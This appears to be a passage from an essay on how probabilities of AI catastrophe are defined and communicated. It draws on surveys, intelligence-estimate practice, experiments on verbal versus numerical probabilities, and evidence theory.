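Definitions of doom vary too. The project defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. If AI took permanent control but left billions of people alive in a prosperous economy, that would not meet this definition, but it might well count as "permanent human disempowerment", which both AI Impacts and the 2026 summit survey included.

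People at the summit interpreted that phrase in different ways. One would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Another put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility and not necessarily bad. A third's estimate came mostly from events such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. The question did not mention AI, but people are likely to quote the answers as estimates of AI risk.

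These choices can change one person's answer severalfold. In an online discussion of the survey, one AI safety researcher put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. The researcher mostly agreed with a colleague that, if AI took over, humans would have about a 25% chance of going extinct in the following 300 years. This researcher's p(doom) is therefore 35% if doom means a takeover, but about 9% if it means extinction (0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875).

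"Loss of control" also has several definitions, and an estimate of 5% means something different under each. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) sets out two official ones. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers describes humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* requires that there is no clear path to regaining control. A model that its developer couldn't reliably shut down for an afternoon might meet the European definition but not the report's. The Singapore Consensus includes cases where people passively cede control to AI, while the *International AI Safety Report* excludes these from its section on loss of control.

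A bill from US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios. The department would have to define those scenarios before its estimate could mean much.

A single p(doom) also combines different possible futures. Suppose one person thinks the risk is 40% if governments do little and 10% if they regulate AI strictly, and considers each equally likely. Another thinks the risk is 25% whatever governments do. Both have a p(doom) of 25%, but the first thinks strict regulation would reduce the risk by 30 percentage points and the second thinks it would have no effect, which is an important difference for a legislator. The three participants who became less worried when policymakers started to pay attention had evidently included society's response in their estimates, since someone who assumed no response would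 have had no reason to change their estimate.

Like a bare percentage, "a real possibility" leaves open what would happen, by when and on what conditions. But a percentage can look complete when it isn't. Forecasters can fix this by stating the event and the date along with the number, as the project did, and by giving separate estimates for different policies if the purpose is to choose between them.

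### Vagueness on purpose

Some statements are vague so that people who disagree can sign them. The Center for AI Safety did not present its 2023 sentence as an estimate. The preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the short statement was meant to "open up discussion". In its announcement, the center also said it hoped to bring the subject further into the range of respectable opinion.

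Requiring signatories to agree on a probability would have defeated this purpose. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project could not agree after eight weeks, and hundreds of scientists and executives would probably not have done better. People can also agree to take a danger seriously without agreeing on how likely it is.

The analysts who wrote the Yugoslavia estimate did not realise that they disagreed. Signatories of the 2023 statement, by contrast, had no reason to think that they shared an estimate of the risk, because nobody had asked them for one. Readers are more likely to be misled, because they may take a long list of eminent names as evidence that experts agree about the size of the risk.

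This kind of agreement also doesn't settle what to do. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei of Anthropic both signed the statement. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its next model, while Anthropic had no plans to release its strongest model but was not slowing development broadly. Both companies could claim to be treating extinction risk as a global priority. The statement helped put the subject on the political agenda, but it could not help anyone judge whether either company was doing enough.

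A survey can look for agreement on action without asking anyone for a probability. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes a survey about AI and national security in which 61% of respondents thought the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI was at least as high as their own risk threshold for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. One respondent's threshold might have been 0.1% and another's 20%, but the result still shows that a majority thought the risk had reached a level that mattered to them. That is closer to a policy judgment than a median p(doom) would be, though it can't show how much safer AI would have to become to change their minds.

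The organisers of a joint statement could instead keep its common sentence and add the range of signatories' anonymous probability estimates for a defined event, much as the 2026 summit did for its attendees. They could write, for example, that all signatories want the risk of extinction from AI treated as a global priority, and that their estimates of its probability by 2100 range from 0.1% to 50%. This would be less tidy, and some people might refuse to sign for fear that journalists would quote only the highest figure. But readers would not mistake agreement about priorities for agreement about the odds.

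## Do numbers cause misunderstanding or false confidence of their own?

Publishing people's probability estimates beside a joint statement would help only if readers understood the figures, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that they would. Other critics worry that a percentage makes decision-makers reckless or makes a guess seem authoritative. Some think probability is the wrong tool when there is so little evidence about the danger.

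### What "a 30% chance of rain" means to the public

In 2002, researchers asked 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" meant. The standard meaning is that when the weather is like today's, at least a little rain falls the next day in three cases out of ten (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, 2005). The other options were that it would rain for 30% of the time or in 30% of the region.

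About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose the standard meaning, but only a fifth to a third of people in each of the other cities did. The most common choice there was "30% of the time", and people tended to rate the standard meaning as the worst of the three. Some people in New York and Berlin explained that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain. The Dutch had been hearing such forecasts since 1975 and most still didn't choose the standard meaning, so experience didn't reliably help. Susan Joslyn and colleagues found similar confusion among 450 American college students. Begley's *20% chance of rain, 100% chance of innumeracy* reports Joslyn as saying that only about half the population understands "a 20% chance of rain".

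These misreadings made little difference to when people said they would take an umbrella. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked how high the chance of rain would have to be before people took one on an hour's errand. The average was 56% among those who chose the standard meaning, 54% among those who chose "30% of the time" and 51% among those who chose "30% of the region". Yet, taken literally, someone who thinks it will rain for 30% of the day believes that rain is certain, which is 70 percentage points too high and worse than the disagreement among Kent's colleagues. One reason the misreadings had so little effect may be that the mistake hardly matters for a short walk. If it rains for 30% of the day, someone outdoors at a random moment has a 30% chance of getting wet.

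These people knew the percentage but not what it referred to. Words don't solve that problem, because "rain is likely" doesn't specify where or for how long either. Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend saying what class of events a percentage refers to. They describe a psychiatrist who used to tell patients that Prozac carried a 30 to 50% chance of a sexual problem, and later learned that many had expected trouble in 30 to 50% of their sexual encounters. Patients seemed less anxious when the psychiatrist said instead that three to five of every ten people taking the drug had such problems.

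This remedy only partly works for AI, because there is no class of similar cases to count. A reader could take "a 10% risk of an AI catastrophe" to mean that one expert in ten expects a catastrophe, or that a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity. A writer can prevent both mistakes by specifying the event, for example "a one-in-ten chance that AI kills everyone by 2100", but can't say what the ten cases are. The probability of an event that can happen only once is hard to explain much better than a young woman in Athens explained a 30% chance of rain. She told the researchers that if we had 100 lives, it would rain tomorrow in 30 of them.

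People can also misjudge a number that states a limit. In a 2016 study, Peter Knapp and colleagues described the risks of a cancer treatment with figures such as "up to 1 in 10", either alone or with a word such as "common". *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that people overestimated the risks in both cases, but overestimated them much more, and disagreed more with one another, when a word was added.

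Mandel and Irwin compared words with numbers in an experiment with 1,202 people in Canada and the United States. Participants read an intelligence forecast about whether half of a group of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. Some read that this was "likely" or "unlikely", some read NATO's official range for the word (60–90% or 10–40%), and some read both. They then estimated the probability the analyst had in mind. People who saw the range came closer to NATO's definition on all three of the study's measures, whether or not they also saw the word. They were also less likely to answer 50%, which people often use to mean they have no idea.

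As in Wintle and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the range could copy it. The result shows that readers recover the size of a probability better from numbers than from words, but not that they understand what the probability is about. The result also weakens the case for the "likely (75%)" format that one commenter suggested for AI safety. The word added nothing to the number in Mandel and Irwin's experiment, and it did harm in Knapp's.

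### Whether numbers make decision-makers reckless

A president who hears "65%" might assume that someone calculated it and act more boldly than if they heard "likely". Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* with 407 national security officials at two American military colleges and 3,017 people recruited online. Most of the officials were lieutenant colonels, colonels or naval officers of similar rank.

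In the first of two experiments, participants read about proposed operations, including a raid to free three American aid workers held by ISIS in Syria. Half read that the hostages were "likely" to be in a certain compound and that, if they were, special forces were "very likely" to bring them out alive. The other half read 65% and 80% instead. Everyone read that the analysts' judgments were subjective and based on incomplete information. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they supported the raid and how strongly they supported waiting for more information. The 208 officials at the National War College and the online participants also judged a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. Each operation had an optimistic, a neutral and a pessimistic version. The 199 officials at Air University saw only the neutral version of the raid.

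| Participants | Operations | Change in support with numbers instead of words |
|---|---|---|
| War College officials | All | −0.10 (not significant) |
| War College officials | Neutral raid | −0.92 |
| Air University officials | Neutral raid | −0.81 |
| Online participants | All | −0.45 |
| Online participants | Neutral raid | −0.98 |

If anything, numbers therefore made people more cautious. They didn't strengthen support for the operations with good prospects, as they would have if people gave more weight to anything that looked precise. They also didn't discourage people from waiting. Among the Air University officials, average support for delay was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. Participants who saw numbers rated themselves slightly more confident in their ability to evaluate the uncertainty, but the difference was not significant.

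Friedman and colleagues conclude that the results contradict the fear that numbers make people reckless. For the officials, though, the evidence of extra caution comes almost entirely from one version of one operation. The numbers may also have described a worse operation than the words did. The researchers turned "likely" into 65%, "very likely" into 80%, and "unlikely", their word for the chance of harming civilians, into 35%. Mosteller and Youtz's averages for how people read these words are 69%, 85% and 16%. A typical reader of the words would have put the chance of a successful rescue at 0.69 × 0.85, or 59%, and the chance of harming civilians at 16%. A reader of the numbers would have got 52% and 35%. The experiment still gives no support to the idea that numbers make people reckless, but the extra caution may have come from the worse odds rather than from the use of numbers.

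There is also evidence that numbers can make people less consistent. *Effects of probability mode on preference reversal* (González-Vallejo and Wallsten, 1992) reports an experiment in which six analysts estimated the chances of certain events in both words and numbers, and 60 other people used the estimates to choose between lotteries and to bid for them. With numbers, people often chose one lottery but bid more for the other, an inconsistency called preference reversal. They did this significantly less often with words. Lotteries have definite prizes and encourage people to calculate, so the result may not carry over to decisions about war or AI.

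Obama received several conflicting numbers before the bin Laden raid. CIA officials told him 60% and 95%, and KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014) reports that other analysts put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at 40%. Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation", explaining that nobody could say definitively that bin Laden was there, which would have been equally true at 95%. In other accounts he concluded that it was a coin flip. He may have used even odds to mean that his advisers disagreed, rather than that the evidence was evenly balanced. He could at least see the disagreement from the numbers, whereas the phrase "strong possibility" had hidden it.

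### Whether numbers make forecasters overconfident

The second experiment in the 2017 study was less favorable to numbers. The War College officials and 1,561 online participants answered 35 questions about world affairs, such as the chances that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Half had to answer with a percentage and half with one of seven phrases, from "remote" to "almost certain". To score the two groups fairly, the researchers sorted the percentages into the same seven categories and gave every answer in a category the same value, so the finer detail in the percentages didn't affect the scores.

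People who answered in numbers had worse Brier scores than people who used phrases, by 14% among the officials and 11% among the online participants. Other ways of converting the phrases into numbers reduced the gap to as little as 6% and 4%. The cause was overconfidence. The answers of officials who used percentages were on average 26 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 19 for those who used phrases, and their extreme answers were too often wrong. Most of the gap came from the weakest forecasters. Without the worst quarter of participants, it fell to 5% among officials and 3% online, and among the better half there was no significant difference.

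This result doesn't contradict the later study by Friedman and colleagues on rounding. That study coarsened forecasts that people had already made, while this one changed how people made their judgments. An untrained forecaster may do better choosing from seven phrases, because this discourages extreme answers. But the scoring again left out misreading, which could easily lose readers more accuracy than the forecaster gained.

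Training may work better than avoiding numbers. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly improved the judgments of national security officials in a study with 1,894 participants. The 2017 paper also cites David Mandel and Alan Barnes, who analyzed real intelligence estimates and found that the analysts were underconfident overall.

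It is harder to know whether people who estimate the risk from AI have this problem, because nobody can score forecasts of extinction to find out which are overconfident. Numbers do allow more extreme claims than a seven-phrase scale, which can't express Yampolskiy's 99.99% or the estimates of about one in a million in the 2022 tournament.

### Who prefers words, and whom readers trust

On average, people prefer to give probabilities in words but receive them in numbers. Erev and Cohen (1990) called this the preference paradox in *Verbal versus numerical probabilities*, and other experiments have found it too. In one study of tweets from the US National Weather Service, 99.9% of the forecasts that mentioned a probability expressed it in words.

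Mandel and Irwin list several reasons why writers prefer words to numbers, including that words take less effort to produce and that writers often believe their readers can't cope with numbers. Beyth-Marom suggested that writers may also like words because it is hard to check whether a vague forecast was right. The belief that readers can't cope with numbers has weak support. According to LeClerc, in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, a small body of research suggests that non-experts can use probabilities in weather forecasts effectively. Readers' preference for numbers is also a reason to be suspicious when a writer claims to use words for their sake, although the rain survey showed that people who prefer numbers don't necessarily understand them.

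People don't consistently find forecasters more credible for using numbers. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019), 258 people imagined following a financial adviser's forecast about a stock. The adviser said either that the stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially or that it had "about a 20% chance" of doing so. If the stock then rose, people found the adviser who gave a number more credible. If it fell, they preferred the one who said "unlikely". When the forecast was "likely" or "about a 70% chance", the choice of words or numbers made no difference.

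Collins and Mandel explain this by directionality. "Unlikely" sounds like advice not to buy, so the adviser gets more credit when the advice works out and more blame when it doesn't. "A 20% chance" is less clearly a recommendation. They suggest that experts give forecasts in numbers and argue for their advice separately. If the pattern holds for AI, a sceptic who calls a catastrophe "unlikely" will seem more credible than one who says "20%", as long as no catastrophe happens, even though both made the same forecast.

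### Numbers that suggest too much evidence

The US National Intelligence Council writes the joint assessments of the American intelligence agencies. In *The Iraq Estimate*, from January 2007, it explained that "assigning precise numerical ratings to such judgments would imply more rigor than we intend". Its estimate on Iran that November left out this explanation but still used words rather than numbers.

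The council was worried about false precision, which is more detail in a number than the evidence supports. Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 12.7% almost certainly has no grounds for preferring that figure to 12% or 14%. Rounding to "about 10%" removes the unsupported digits, but the council also objected that even a round number may lead readers to think somebody has measured or calculated the risk.

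Part of the reply is that people also make claims when they use probability words. The council defined "likely" as a greater than even chance, and used "we cannot rule out" for events that were unlikely or even remote but serious enough to mention. But it used words such as "may" and "suggest" when it could not judge the likelihood at all, much as Kent wanted to reserve "possible" for events without odds. No percentage means that the likelihood can't be judged. Someone who has no idea but has to give a number may well say 50%, which a reader could mistake for a judgment that the odds are even.

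A range such as 1 to 20% is the simplest way to show that an estimate is rough. It doesn't have to make a forecast look weak. In the climate experiment, readers of "10–33%" expected more scientists to agree than readers of "unlikely" did. But readers have to know what a range represents. Amodei's 10 to 25% could mean that he can't choose between those figures, or that he expects the lower one if governments act and the higher one if they don't. And anyone deciding whether a precaution is worth taking may still need a single figure from within the range.

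Another answer is to rate confidence separately, as the council did. High confidence generally meant good information or a question that allowed a solid judgment, and low confidence meant scant, questionable or fragmentary information. This works well when the two ratings are kept separate, but the Iran estimate, reprinted in CIA's *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran’s Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*, often mixed them. The agencies assessed "with low confidence that Iran probably has imported" some material usable in a nuclear weapon. A reader could conclude that the odds were better than even but the evidence was poor, or could lower the odds because of the low confidence. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2008) doubted that the two ratings were independent. The IPCC experts who moved their ranges towards 50% when they saw "medium confidence" evidently combined the two as well.

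Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill have proposed a way to combine the two ratings. Experts would rank the probability distributions in the scientific literature from most to least plausible. A medium-confidence range would cover only the most plausible ones, and a high-confidence range would cover more, so it would be at least as wide. An expert might then put a risk at 5 to 15% with medium confidence and at 1 to 40% with high confidence. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* objects that even climate science has too few distributions based on all the evidence, and no principled way to rank them. AI risk has far fewer. An AI researcher could give both ranges, but they would be personal judgments.

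### Two people who say 10%

The trouble with a bare number is easiest to see when two people give the same one for different reasons. Suppose a hydrologist and a visitor both put the chance that a river floods a town next year at 10%. The hydrologist has records of 1,000 years on comparable rivers, with floods in 100 of them. The visitor has glanced at the river and thinks that the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, which also gives

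0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 19% = 10%

Both should consider the same bet on a flood fair and make the same choice about a temporary barrier that would cost $15 million and prevent $100 million of damage in a flood. At 10%, the expected damage is $10 million, so neither would buy the barrier if they cared only about the average cost.

The hydrologist and the visitor should disagree about whether to pay for a survey that would reveal the true risk. The visitor thinks there is an even chance that the survey will show a 19% risk. In that case the barrier would prevent $19 million of expected damage at a cost of $15 million, a gain of $4 million, so the survey is worth up to $2 million to the visitor. It is worth practically nothing to the hydrologist, because the records nearly rule out a risk above 15%. A flood would raise the hydrologist's estimate for the following year to about 10.1% and the visitor's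 to about 18%.

A single probability is therefore enough for a decision that has to be made now, but not for deciding whether to wait and learn more, which is often the choice with AI. A range helps by showing how far an estimate might move. The hydrologist could say "8 to 12%" and the visitor "1 to 19%". Labelling the visitor's figure "10%, low confidence" would warn readers that it could change, but not by how much. Neither method removes the guesswork, because the visitor made up the 1% and the 19% too. Most people who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe are closer to the visitor than to the hydrologist, so their ranges are also guesses.

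### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn proposes a different way to separate these two people, using a branch of mathematics called evidence theory. An expert divides a total of 1 into three parts: *C*, certainty that a catastrophe will happen, *N*, certainty that it won't, and *I*, ignorance. Two measures follow from these:

Belief = *C*

Plausibility = 1 − *N* = *C* + *I*

Belief measures the evidence for a catastrophe, and Plausibility measures what remains possible after subtracting the evidence against it. Lohn illustrates the difference with a witness, Mrs Peacock, who is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The jury has a Belief of 0.8 that Mustard is guilty. The other 0.2 counts as ignorance, because an unreliable witness's accusation is not evidence either way. Since there is no evidence that he is innocent, the Plausibility of his guilt is 1.

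To get an ordinary probability from the three parts, Lohn ignores the ignorance and calculates

*p* = *C* / (*C* + *N*)

The hydrologist and the visitor might then look like this:

| | *C* (Belief) | *N* | *I* | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrologist | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 10% |
| Visitor | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 10% |

These values show the difference that the shared 10% concealed. Single probabilities could also conceal agreement between opponents in the AI debate. Lohn points out that the sceptics and the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, with initial medians of 0.1% and 25%, could in principle have had the same Belief in a catastrophe, 0.0005. The sceptics would have had a good deal of evidence against one (*N* = 0.4995) and the concerned group almost none (*N* = 0.0015), so they would have disagreed only about the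 case against catastrophe. Nobody asked the groups for these values, and Lohn thinks that their arguments suggest different levels of Belief.

Ignorance matters even more when someone combines several experts' estimates. In Lohn's example, one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain, and each has independent evidence. If everything else is ignorance, neither has any reason to rule a catastrophe out. Their combined Belief is

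1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32

which is higher than either started with, and the Plausibility is 1. But if the first expert is 85% certain that there will be no catastrophe and the second is 80% certain, they mostly agree that it won't happen. They agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, while the remaining 0.29 is conflict. One standard method, Dempster's rule, discards the conflict and rescales the rest:

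0.03 / (0.03 + 0.68) ≈ 0.042

So the same two figures, 15% and 20%, can give a combined Belief of 32% or 4%, depending on what the experts meant by the remainder. Another method, Yager's rule, treats the conflict as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Both rules assume independent evidence, but AI researchers have often read the same papers. For experts who share evidence, Lohn suggests a method closer to averaging.

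The approach has its own kind of false precision. An expert who can't justify one number now has to supply two, and Lohn accepts that these are also attempts to quantify the unknowable. The conversion to a probability also depends heavily on how the ignorance is divided. The formula gives the visitor 10% only because it divides the ignorance in the same ratio as a tiny amount of evidence. Dividing it equally between flood and no flood would give 0.01 + 0.45, or 46%. Belief and Plausibility also don't settle whether the $15 million barrier is worth building, since it is a waste of money if the town goes by the visitor's Belief of 1% and a bargain if it goes by the Plausibility of 91%.

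Despite the subtitle *Quantifying Uncertainty Without Probability*, Lohn advises policymakers to keep asking experts for probabilities, as well as asking the questions about evidence. Someone who wants AI risk stated in numbers could accept all of this.

The names of the two measures may cause more trouble than the mathematics. Lohn considers it an advantage that "belief" and "plausibility" are already familiar words, but readers interpret familiar words in their own ways. Lohn describes an expert with almost no evidence either way, whose probability of catastrophe is 25% and whose Plausibility is 99.7%. A newspaper could accurately report that the expert considers an AI catastrophe 99.7% plausible, and many readers would conclude that it was almost certain.
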